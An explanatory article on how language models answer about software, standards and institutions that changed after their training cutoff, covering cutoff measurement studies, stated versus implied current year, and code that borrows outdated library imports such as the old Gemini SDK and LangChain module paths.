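# How AI models handle tools, standards and institutions newer than their training data

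## What counts as newer than the training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that their developers collect up to some date. People use the models for months or years afterward, while software, standards and institutions change, so users eventually ask about things that appeared after that date.

In an ordinary case, a programmer in late November 2026 asks an AI assistant how to limit Gemini 4 Neon's "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a language model produces before its final reply. Gemini 4 Neon is a Google model that has been generally available since 18 November. The right answer, given in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), is to choose one of four thinking levels. The older `thinking_budget` setting, which capped the reasoning at a number of tokens (word fragments), now produces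 an error.

An assistant whose training text ended earlier in the year might recommend `thinking_budget`, which worked on older Gemini models, or insist that Google has no model called Gemini 4 Neon. It might also say it knows nothing about the model, or search for Google's documentation and answer from that. It could even be mostly right by luck, because some earlier Gemini models had thinking levels too. An answer copied from one of those would fail only if the programmer picked the MINIMAL level, which Neon rejects. The confident wrong answer does the most harm because it looks just like a correct one until the program runs.

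Much of the evidence on this problem comes from software, particularly from application programming interfaces (APIs), the named functions and rules through which a program uses a library or service. APIs change often and their owners date the changes, so it is fairly easy to tell which answer was right on a given day.

### Fixed weights and the training cutoff

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. The weights stop changing when training ends, so conversations do not alter them. If a user corrects the assistant about `thinking_budget` on Monday, a different user on Tuesday will get the same wrong answer.

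The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. Developers publish cutoff dates, but they don't all define them the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives both the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which Anthropic considers what the model knows to be fullest and most dependable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates fall in June 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the data in July 2025. The model learned something from the five months in between, but not much. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge of a given subject is good, can be earlier than either published date.

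In Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a recorded conference talk from 2026, Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind estimated that models are released six to twelve months after their data cutoff. The gap is longer when a developer reuses a dataset for the next generation of models. He said developers gather and clean the data, run a long first phase of training (pre-training), run a second phase that shapes the model's abilities and manner (post-training), and then test the model, often going back and forth between post-training and testing.

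| Model | Published cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | by 9 November 2026 | 4–5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2–3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4–5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2026 | just over 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 | 5–6; 19–20 in some domains |
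| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | about 10 |

The cutoffs come from the developers' documentation. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models in the current Claude line-up. The other sources are the pages for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) and Google's *Gemini models*. McDonald's range fits Gemini 3 Pro well, but the recent Claude and GPT models do better than that range.

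Gemini 3.8 Flash is unusual because its cutoff varies by domain. Google DeepMind warns users that the model's knowledge is current to March 2026 in some domains but stops at January 2025 in others, and doesn't list which. Even when a model's page gives a single date, its knowledge can therefore end more than a year earlier in some domains than in others.

For the person asking, the gap that matters is the time between the model's training cutoff and the day of the question, which keeps growing after release for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Astra will run on Amazon's cloud until at least 8 September 2027, more than sixteen months after its training text ends. In September 2026, Google was still serving its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users "until further notice",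 about twenty months after their January 2025 cutoff.

Newer information can still reach a model through its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Retrieval adds text found on the web or in a set of documents to the prompt. A developer can also include news in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's conversation. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which has a May 2026 cutoff. In it, Anthropic tells the model that it suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic also tells the model that these events fall after its training data, and instructs it to confirm them if asked and to check for later developments when it can search. Anthropic evidently thought that without the notice the model might deny the suspension had happened.

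When nothing in the prompt helps, a model can still abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Anthropic (2026) measures abstention by asking models factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting them look anything up, and marking each answer right, wrong or declined. A model that knows more is not necessarily more cautious at the limits of its knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often.

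### Changed rules and new names

A subject can be new in more than one way, and the differences affect how easily a model could notice.

Sometimes a name appears in the training data, but the rule behind it has since changed. Google launched its Interactions API, one of the routes by which programs use Gemini models, in December 2025. On 6 May 2026, according to its log of API changes (Google, 2026), the company announced that it would rename the `outputs` part of each response `steps`. The new format became the default on 26 May, and Google set 8 June for the removal of the old one. GPT-6 Astra's training text stops on 30 April, so anything the model learned about the API was in a format due to be removed less than six weeks later. Because the API kept its name, a question about it would look familiar to the model and the name would not indicate that the format had changed.

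A changed rule may not cause a visible failure. `temperature` is a long-standing setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. When Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in July 2026, it stopped supporting custom `temperature` values, and Google Cloud warned that the service would ignore any that a program sets. An assistant can therefore recommend a `temperature` value that has no effect, and the program will still run. The outdated `thinking_budget` is an easier mistake to notice because it stops the program.

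In other cases the name is new but resembles one the model knows. The US government had a Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's Transparency Hub, its public summary of model tests, notes that the body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A model that knows only the older name could easily take the extra "S" for a typing error. It would be partly right, since the institution is the same and some of what the model learned about CAISI presumably still holds. Gemini 4 Neon also resembles things that came before it, but it is a separate product with some rules of its own. A name doesn't show how similar two things are, and the resemblance can lead to borrowing, in which a model answers about an unfamiliar thing using the rules of a familiar one.

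Some new names don't resemble any that appear in the training data. Google admits customers to its Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity through the Fairwind Program, a name that doesn't suggest Google, AI or security. If a user asked what the Fairwind Program requires and gave no context, a model would have very little related information to draw on. The gap should be easier to notice than with a more familiar name, although the model could still invent a plausible description, such as a sailing scheme or a wind-power subsidy.

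These categories depend on the model as well as the subject. The name "Interactions API" is new to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose knowledge stops at January 2025. For GPT-6 Astra, it is a known name with a changed rule. Neither the name nor the rule will be new to a later model trained on plenty of text about `steps`.

### What the model has learned

What counts as newer than the training data also depends on what the model learned in training. A model may never have seen the new fact, may have seen only a little about it, or may have learned it but not use it unless something in the prompt calls for it. All three cases can produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone may not show which one occurred.

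Google launched its PaLM 2 model in 2023 together with a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for using the model's API. The model's training data contained nothing about the SDK, because engineers were still writing it when the model shipped. This happens with practically every model. Schmid and McDonald (2026) write in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* that Google's models "don't know about themselves when they're trained".

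Google later replaced that SDK with a new one, just as its models were getting good at using the old one. In the talk on Conffab, McDonald described giving the same prompt to Gemini 2.0 and, about a year later, to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models wrote much the same code. Gemini 2.5 Flash still used the old SDK to call Gemini 1.0, which Google had already shut down, so the user's first program failed.

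Schmid and McDonald wrote 117 prompts asking for Python or TypeScript code that uses Gemini, and counted any answer that used an old SDK as a failure. With no help, the Gemini 2.5 models scored zero. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 8 of the 117 prompts (6.8 percent), and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in May 2026, passed more than 70 percent.

McDonald reads those scores roughly as a progression from never having seen the new SDK, to having seen a little of it, to having learned it, and credits the jump at 3.5 Flash to a more recent cutoff and to post-training on the SDK itself. Cutoff dates don't explain all the differences, though, because Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same published cutoff, January 2025, yet only Gemini 3 Pro scored above zero. Either Gemini 3 Pro was exposed to later material in some other way, or it was the stronger model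 and made better use of the same limited material. The test is also rough, as McDonald concedes, because it checks which SDK the code uses but not whether the code works.

The remaining failures of Gemini 3.5 Flash are harder to interpret. A model that uses the new SDK on seven prompts in ten has clearly learned that it exists. On the other three, it may lack some detail, or it may know enough and still fall back on the old SDK. McDonald pointed out that falling back is likely when the prompt names an older Gemini model. That model's name often appears beside the old SDK in the training text, so including it makes the old code more likely. The old-version default is giving the outdated answer despite having learned the current one. One way to distinguish it from ignorance is to name the new SDK in the prompt without describing it. If the model then writes correct code, it already knew how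 to use the new SDK.

A reminder is enough for a model that learned the new rule in training but does not apply it, while a model whose training data did not include the rule needs the documentation.

### Why a convention is harder than a fact

Some changes involve a single fact, such as an agency's new name. An answer about it is either right or wrong, and one correction fixes a wrong answer. Changes to software platforms, technical standards and professional conventions are harder to handle, because many rules change together and each makes sense only alongside the others.

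Google's Antigravity Agent, an AI system that plans tasks, runs code and edits files, shows how this goes. In September 2026 Google replaced the May version with a new one. Developers who read only the agent's final text had to change one name. Those who ran its tools on their own machines had much more to do:

- The function for creating a file went from `write_file` to `write_to_file`, and its inputs from `path` and `content` to `TargetFile`, `CodeContent` and two more.
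- To edit a file, the old agent sent a complete new version of it. The new agent sends a replacement for a stated range of lines, through a function called `replace_file_content`.
- The new agent has functions for finding files and searching inside them. The old one had none, and used general shell commands instead.
- Running shell commands and searching the web stayed as they were.

The May version was due to shut down on 5 October, eighteen days after the new one appeared.

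Suppose a task involves six rules that changed after an assistant was trained, and the assistant has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, it gets all six right only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). They are probably not independent, since code that begins in the old style tends to continue in it. The result is then wrong nearly throughout but consistent, so checking it for contradictions won't reveal the errors.

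A mixture of old and new can be worse. The assistant might know the name `replace_file_content` and the new inputs but keep the May assumption that the agent always sends the whole file. Its code would look up to date, but the first time the agent corrected ten lines of a thousand-line file, the code would save those ten lines and discard the rest. Shell commands and web searches would work as before, giving the programmer some reason to trust everything else.

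Looking things up helps less here than with a single fact, because someone first has to suspect the right assumption. A search for the inputs of `replace_file_content` will confirm that their names are correct, but the mistake is in what the code does with those inputs. A programmer who has just confirmed the names has little reason to check that.

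## What models know about their own cutoff and today's date

A model has no direct record of when its training data end. Many of the passages it learns from carry no date, and nothing marks a passage as one of the last. Web text in the training data can't supply the cutoff either, because it was written before the model was finished. The developer may have put the date in the system prompt or in the example conversations used for post-training. Otherwise, when a user asks for the cutoff, the model may guess from the latest events in its training data or repeat something it learned about an older chatbot.

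A model's weights are fixed after training, so it can get today's date only from its prompt or a tool. Without either, it has to guess, and its guess tends to fall near the date its training data ends.

### Measuring a cutoff from outside

An outsider can estimate a model's cutoff by asking about dated events and seeing when the right answers stop. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, did this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They sampled about 80,000 news items, grouped them by story, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions. They then reviewed the drafts by hand and kept those whose answers people could not have known before the news broke. A question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 meets that standard, but one asking for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 doesn't.

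Each model's prompt included instructions to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

Single scores are noisy. A model that knows nothing about a tennis semi-final still has an even chance of naming the winner. Pęzik and colleagues therefore used changepoint detection, which looks for dates where the average score shifts and stays shifted. The algorithm cuts the date-ordered scores into segments. In the usual version for finding shifts in an average, it picks the cuts that make this total as small as possible:

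Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of cuts)

Every extra cut makes the segments fit the scores better but also adds a penalty of β. Adding a cut at a lasting fall from 1.7 to nearly zero improves the fit by more than β, but adding one for a single lucky guess in 2025 doesn't. The algorithm doesn't require the number of drops in advance, which matters because many models have two.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own claim | Measured drops | Refusals before and after each drop |
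|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 6.5% before both, 77.0% after |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 28.7%, 46.8%, 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 5.9%, 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | near zero before May 2024, 46.1% after |
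| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 0.4%, 12.6% |

The "near zero" figure for Gemma 3 27B is calculated from its overall refusal rate of 14 percent, almost all of which comes from refusals after May 2024.

xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 until late 2024, then its score dropped at about the cutoff date xAI gives. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked the model for its cutoff, it gave a date about a year too early. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years before its measured drop and nearly three years before the cutoff OpenAI gives.

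September 2021 is the real cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Three other models in the test also gave that date: OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B, OpenChat 3.5 and, in some answers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models may be repeating the many web pages that say ChatGPT's knowledge ends in September 2021. For GPT-OSS-120B, Pęzik and colleagues suggest very cautious post-training or poor self-assessment as the cause. Whatever the cause, asking a model for its cutoff is a bad way to find out. A few models give dates that are too late. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave April 2025, three months after its last measured drop.

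A model's stated cutoff is also a poor guide to which questions it will answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021 but declined only 5.9 percent of questions about the period up to September 2023. Grok-4 likewise answered questions about events up to about a year after its stated cutoff, mostly correctly.

### What the refusals hide

Refusals and wrong answers both score zero, so a model's score can drop because it answers wrongly or because it declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95.1 percent of questions about events after December 2024. It may have known some of the answers, if its post-training taught it to stop answering questions about events after a certain date. The measured drop marks the date after which a model stops giving right answers, and its knowledge could extend somewhat later.

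GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, still attempted 67.8 percent of the questions after September 2023, but its average score was only 0.19. At most 19 percent of its answers can have scored above zero, so it gave a completely wrong answer to at least 48 percent of the questions. By the same calculation, Gemma 3 4B gave a completely wrong answer to at least 73 percent after its January 2024 drop. The prompt had told both models to say so if they didn't know, an instruction users rarely give.

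The early drops are harder to explain. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, almost two years before Anthropic's stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have had a first round of training on data up to early 2023 and a smaller selection of later text. But twelve of the 35 models they tested had their first drop in the same month, and those twelve came from nine companies. The nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a round of training then. More likely, something common to all of them changed, such as the web text available to developers or the difficulty of the benchmark's questions. An early drop is therefore weaker evidence about a particular model's training than a final one.

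The newest model on the public *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, kept by Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, is Mistral Large, released in December 2025. The leaderboard also includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Adding a model with a cutoff after October 2025 would require new questions, because the current ones stop there. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has a June 2026 cutoff, so every current question would fall inside its training period and its scores would show no drop. The leaderboard lists no developer-stated cutoff for Mistral Large, so the only guide is the last drop in its scores, in September 2024, more than a year before its release.

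### Knowledge fades before the cutoff

The leaderboard gives each model's average score month by month, and for some models the score falls gradually near the end of the training data. GPT-5, for which OpenAI states a cutoff of 30 September 2024, scored 1.86 on events of May 2024, 1.46 on June, 0.91 on July and 0.51 on September, a drop of nearly three-quarters from May. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.50 in December 2024 to 0.62 in February 2025 and 0.14 in May, although the leaderboard lists its stated cutoff as August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro dropped more steeply, from 1.57 in November 2024 to 0.14 in January 2025, the month Google gives as its cutoff.

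One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years. Text gathered in September includes the first news reports about August, but not the analyses, encyclopedia entries, court rulings and tutorials that will mention August later. A model is less likely to learn a fact that appears once or twice in its training data than one that appears hundreds of times. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gives January 2026 as the end of both the training data and reliable knowledge, which would rule out a decline in knowledge over several months before the cutoff. Until it has questions from 2026, *LLMLagBench* can't test whether the newest models really avoid this decline.

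The lag can be much longer for subjects that people keep revising. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff", defined for a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised 2023 cutoff, but the tax rules it learned are mostly those of 2022.

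To find that version they used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

and a lower number means the text surprises the model less. They took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, left out the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which companies often keep to themselves, so its use is mainly with open models.

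As expected, models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia articles from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the dataset. But RedPajama, an open model from 2023, best matched articles from mid-2019, even though its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly copies large parts of the web, and a copy made in 2023 still contains many pages written years earlier. Developers also try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ by a few characters or a citation number. As a result, RedPajama contained many old versions, and over 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents dated from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues also found Wikipedia articles in Falcon's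 web dataset. Its developers had left out every page from Wikipedia's own site, but the dataset included other sites that had copied the articles.

When they repeated the test with *New York Times* articles, the effective cutoff matched the stated one. A newspaper article about March 2020 doesn't have dozens of older versions competing with it. Software documentation is more like a Wikipedia article, because its owner rewrites it in place while old copies and tutorials stay online. A model's effective cutoff for a changed rule may well be earlier than any cutoff measured with news questions, such as those in *LLMLagBench*.

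### The year a model states and the year it implies

Even a model that gives a good answer to "What year is it?" may not use that answer elsewhere. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) compared the year a model states with the year its grammar implies.

The Stanford team found a model's implied year by giving it the words "In 1960 there" and looking at the probabilities of the next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They repeated this for other years, and the implied year was the first for which the present and future words were together more probable than the past ones. For example, if "was" is more probable after "In 2022 there" but "will" is more probable after "In 2023 there", the implied year is 2023. The result held when they changed the wording and when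 they put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2023".

To find the stated year, they simply asked, in ten different ways, and averaged the answers.

For 13 base models, which have been through pre-training only, the implied year was off from the true end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for estimates from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method. The comparison is slightly unfair because Cheng and colleagues were looking for the version of Wikipedia a model predicts best, and for RedPajama that version really was years old. A model's verbs can imply roughly the right end date for its data even if the model has learned mostly old versions of individual pages.

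Facts turned out to be a poor way to work out the current year. The team asked small OLMo 2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with their training data, for the "most recent" winner or holder of 18 things, including the Summer Olympics and the US presidency. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4 percent of the time and a real but older answer 81 percent of the time.

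### Where each year comes from

Because OLMo 2's training data is open, the researchers could check where each model's implied year came from. Pre-training had two stages, and the second used newer, more carefully chosen text. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Counts of how often each year appeared near each verb tense in the data moved in the same direction, so the models seem to have picked up the implied year from ordinary sentences about the past and future.

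The models stated a consistent year only after supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and replies. Before fine-tuning, the smaller base model was asked for the year in ten ways, and its answers averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 every time.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning data to find the cause. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, and so all the years, the model still consistently gave one year, but that year was 2021. When they instead added 200 to every year in the examples, it gave 2223. Fine-tuning apparently teaches a model to settle on a single year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which one.

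The two years also seem to come from different mechanisms. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the team found a small component of the internal state, at the last token of the year, that controls the verb tense. Copying that component from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changed the verb to match, while copying a random component did not. They found no comparable component for the stated year. When they switched off parts of the network, the parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those that mattered for "Current year:".

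### What changes when the prompt gives the date

If the two years have separate sources, correcting one may not change the other. The researchers tried three ways of updating the 1-billion-parameter model. They put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, for each year from 1900 to 2250. They also tested the models they had fine-tuned on shifted dates for eight target years, and they edited the weights directly for the same eight years.

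| Method | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | Exactly right for 94.6% of targets | Exactly right for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted dates | Within one year for all eight targets | Exactly right for one, within three years for three |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | Exactly right for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the implied year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all eight |

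The model that scored 94.6 percent had also seen a year in its system prompt during fine-tuning. Without that training, the model stated the right year for only 50.7 percent of the targets. Developers can fix this part of the problem by training models on prompts that include a date.

The year implied by the model's verbs stayed between 2019 and 2030 across all the target years. With 1988 in the prompt, the model gave 1988 as the current year, but its verbs still implied 2022. With 2058 in the prompt, its verbs implied 2030. Fine-tuning on shifted dates worked better for years fairly close to the original data, but a model fine-tuned to state 2223 still had an implied year of 2022. Direct editing could change either the stated year or the implied year, but changing one barely affected the other.

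These are small, open models, far weaker than the assistants most people use. The team also tried prompting on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The best, Qwen 3.5 27B, stated the right year every time, and its implied year was right for 53.3 percent of the targets. Qwen 3.5 9B also stated the right year every time, but its implied year was right for only 1.1 percent. Larger models did not always do better, as Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. These results don't show whether a frontier model in 2026 would fail in the same way.

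The target years are also more extreme than those an assistant usually encounters. A model in real use is a year or two past its cutoff, and nobody seriously tells it that the year is 2223 or 1900. The small model's verbs did imply 2029 when the prompt gave that year. Its errors in everyday use might be only a year or two, but in software that is often long enough for the rules to change.

A date should affect more than verb tense, and it can change factual answers. In *ViAdminShift* (2026), four models gave outdated Vietnamese provinces less often when the system prompt included a date after the country's 2025 reform. Getting models to answer as if their cutoff were earlier seems harder. When Gao and colleagues told models to do this in a 2025 experiment cited in *ViAdminShift*, the instruction suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19 percent of cases for models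 without reasoning.

A date in the prompt still helps, because a model can't work out how old its knowledge is without one. The model also needs its cutoff date, which it may have wrong. If the prompt gave Grok-4 a date of August 2025, the model could subtract its mistaken cutoff of late 2023 and conclude that its knowledge was nearly two years old, when it was actually about nine months old. A developer can avoid that error by putting both the current date and the correct cutoff in the prompt, provided the model accepts them. Some models treat a true current date as a trick or a test.

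Even with both dates right, a model can work out only how much time has passed. The assistant asked about Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 could correctly state the month and that its training data ended in the spring, and still recommend `thinking_budget`, because the dates don't show which settings Google has changed since.

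## How models answer from the nearest familiar thing

A model can write a fluent answer about a library, standard or institution missing from its training data by drawing on the most similar one it learned about. The answer usually looks competent because most of it is correct for that similar one.

### How one familiar line leads to the next

Language models generate text one token at a time, a process that *No More Import Errors* (2026) describes for computer code. The model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule then picks one token, often the most probable. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

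Nothing in this loop checks the text against the current library. Suppose a programmer asks for Python code that connects to the Gemini API. In the training text of a model from 2024, the words "Python" and "Gemini API" appear near many short scripts, most of which begin by importing Google's old library, so the old import is a very probable first line. Once the model has written that line, it continues from it, which makes the old library's second line more probable too, and by the fifth line the model is unlikely to switch to another library.

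A model's early choice can even rule out every correct answer. LangChain, a popular library for building applications on top of language models, used to keep its PDF reader in a module called `langchain.document_loaders`. The reader is now in `langchain_community.document_loaders`. A model that has already written `from langchain.`, including the dot, can no longer name the right module. Joseph Spracklen, who led an earlier study of invented package names, says in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that models can "pin themselves in a corner" like this. A model can't delete what it has already written in its final answer, so it continues with the likeliest text. Models that reason before answering can draft the code and fix it first, but only if they detect a problem in it.

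The finished text doesn't show which parts the model knew and which it carried over from something familiar. The model may have given one token a probability of 0.99 and the next 0.4, but they look the same on the screen. Even the probabilities mostly measure how well a token continues the text, not whether a function exists, so a line borrowed from a very common pattern can get a high probability and still be wrong.

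Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, also blames training, saying in the same article that developers rarely train models to admit they don't know. This is less true of factual questions than it used to be. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, declined nearly all questions about events after its cutoff. But a sixty-line program contains dozens of names, and few programmers expect a warning about each one.

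### Earlier versions, rivals and conventions

Sometimes the familiar pattern belongs to an earlier version of the same thing. Engineers use SysML, a standard language, to describe complex systems such as aircraft, and its second version has a different textual notation from its first. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write SysML v2. The models often produced fragments in the style of version 1 or of UML, an older and more general modeling language. When they wrote OpenQASM 3, a language for quantum circuits, the models also mixed in notation from earlier versions, and none of their programs did its task. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from a simple shortage of examples. A model may have seen so much of the old version that the old pattern outweighs the correct one.

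In other cases the pattern comes from a competing or related tool. Huawei released a programming language called Cangjie in June 2024, and models fall back on Python, Rust, Java and Swift when they try to write it.

A model can also follow a general convention of the field rather than copy a single product. JavaScript programmers install packages from a registry called npm, and many packages have names of the form `@organization/package`. Code for the web framework Ember imports modules with names like `@ember/service`. Models tell users to install `@ember/service`, which would be right for most names of that form, but Ember ships the module inside its main package, so there is no package of that name to install. Outside software, a model asked how to join Google's Fairwind Program could describe an application form and a vetting step only because access programs tend to have them.

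Where the model's answer came from affects how easily a user can catch the mistake. An answer borrowed from an earlier version used to be right, so a web search will turn up old tutorials that confirm it. A search is more likely to expose a rule borrowed from a rival product, because that rule was never right for the product in question. An answer built from a convention may not be right for any product.

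### From google-generativeai to google-genai

Code written for Google's Gemini SDK shows the borrowing line by line. In late 2024, Google introduced the Python library `google-genai` to replace `google-generativeai`. The slides from McDonald's talk on Conffab reproduce the outdated program that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote. The right-hand column below gives the equivalent lines from Google's official migration guide.

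| Step | What the models wrote | Current equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Load the library | `import google.generativeai as genai` | `from google import genai` |
| Supply the access key | `genai.configure(api_key=...)` | `client = genai.Client()` |
| Choose a model | `model = genai.GenerativeModel('gemini-pro')` | `model='gemini-3.5-flash'`, inside the request |
| Send the request | `model.generate_content("...")` | `client.models.generate_content(model=..., contents="...")` |
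| Read the reply | `response.text` | `response.text` |

The main difference is that a program using the new library first creates a client, which can read the access key from the computer's settings, and then sends every request through it. The old library managed the connection to Google's service internally, and a program worked directly with a model object.

The old program fails at different points depending on which library is installed. If only the new library is installed, the first line fails because `google.generativeai` isn't there. If the old library is still installed, the first three lines run, but the request fails because `gemini-pro` refers to the retired Gemini 1.0. The user then sees an error about a model name and may fix only that. The fix may well work, since Google's guide pairs the old library with a current model name in its "before" examples, but the program would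 still use a library that Google has deprecated.

Both libraries are usually called `genai` in code, so it is easy to write a program that is only half updated. It can start with the correct new import and then call `genai.GenerativeModel(...)`, which is from the old library. McDonald's slides show an instruction file that Google wrote for AI coding tools. The file lists that call as a mistake to avoid, along with `stream=True`, the old way to receive a reply piece by piece. The new library has a separate function for this, `generate_content_stream`.

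The same file warns against importing the old error type, `GoogleAPIError`, from a different Google package. If other Google software has already installed that package, the import succeeds. The mistake then stays hidden until a request fails and the program doesn't catch the error.

Conffab's text of the slides also mixes the old and new packages. A JavaScript example loads the new package, `@google/genai`, but tries to use `GoogleGenerativeAI`, the main class of the old one. The migration guide uses `GoogleGenAI`. The mistake is easy to miss and could be on the slide or in the transcription.

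A model that borrows from the old library gets some parts right because much of the old knowledge still holds. The new library keeps the names `generate_content` and `response.text`. Settings such as `top_p` and `max_output_tokens` also keep their names, though they move into a `config` argument, and both libraries accept images in the same common Python format.

The correct answer has since changed again. Google now advises coding tools to use `client.interactions.create`, part of the Interactions API, for new applications unless they need a feature that only the older `generate_content` offers. In Google's example, the request goes into `input` instead of `contents`. Google also warns on the same page that coding tools often suggest the old library and Gemini 1.5 models. A model that has fully learned the migration guide will avoid both mistakes but can still recommend `generate_content`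 for new applications.

### Wrong imports and invented packages

In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) looked for library errors in 100 Python files generated by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. They picked 100 public projects built on fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, had ChatGPT turn each into a written task, and checked the tasks by hand before giving them to the models. Two annotators, who agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.86), compared the imports with the official documentation. They found 228 errors in 84 of the files.

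| Error | Count | Files | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real component, wrong location | 93 | 81 | `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models`, when it is in `langchain_openai` |
| Missing import | 79 | 54 | Code uses AutoGen without loading it |
| Invented import | 28 | 25 | `OpenAIGym` from `openai` |
| Outdated import | 17 | 17 | `import openai` in place of the newer `from openai import OpenAI` |
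| Unused import | 11 | 9 | Code loads `requests` and never uses it |

Missing and unused imports, which make up 90 of the 228, look like carelessness. Another 110, or 48 percent, are wrong locations and outdated imports, the errors a model would make if it borrowed from an earlier version, although some of those locations may not have been right in any version. The 84 percent figure is a poor guide to code in general, because Majdoub and colleagues chose frameworks known for frequent breaking changes.

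They also asked GPT-5.2, which gave its own cutoff as August 2025, for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF. It wrote about 60 lines, including five that imported LangChain components. LangChain had split into several packages, and GPT-5.2 used the new packages for two components and the old locations for the other three, so the program failed. The component names were all real, and each would have looked right to anyone who had used LangChain a few years earlier.

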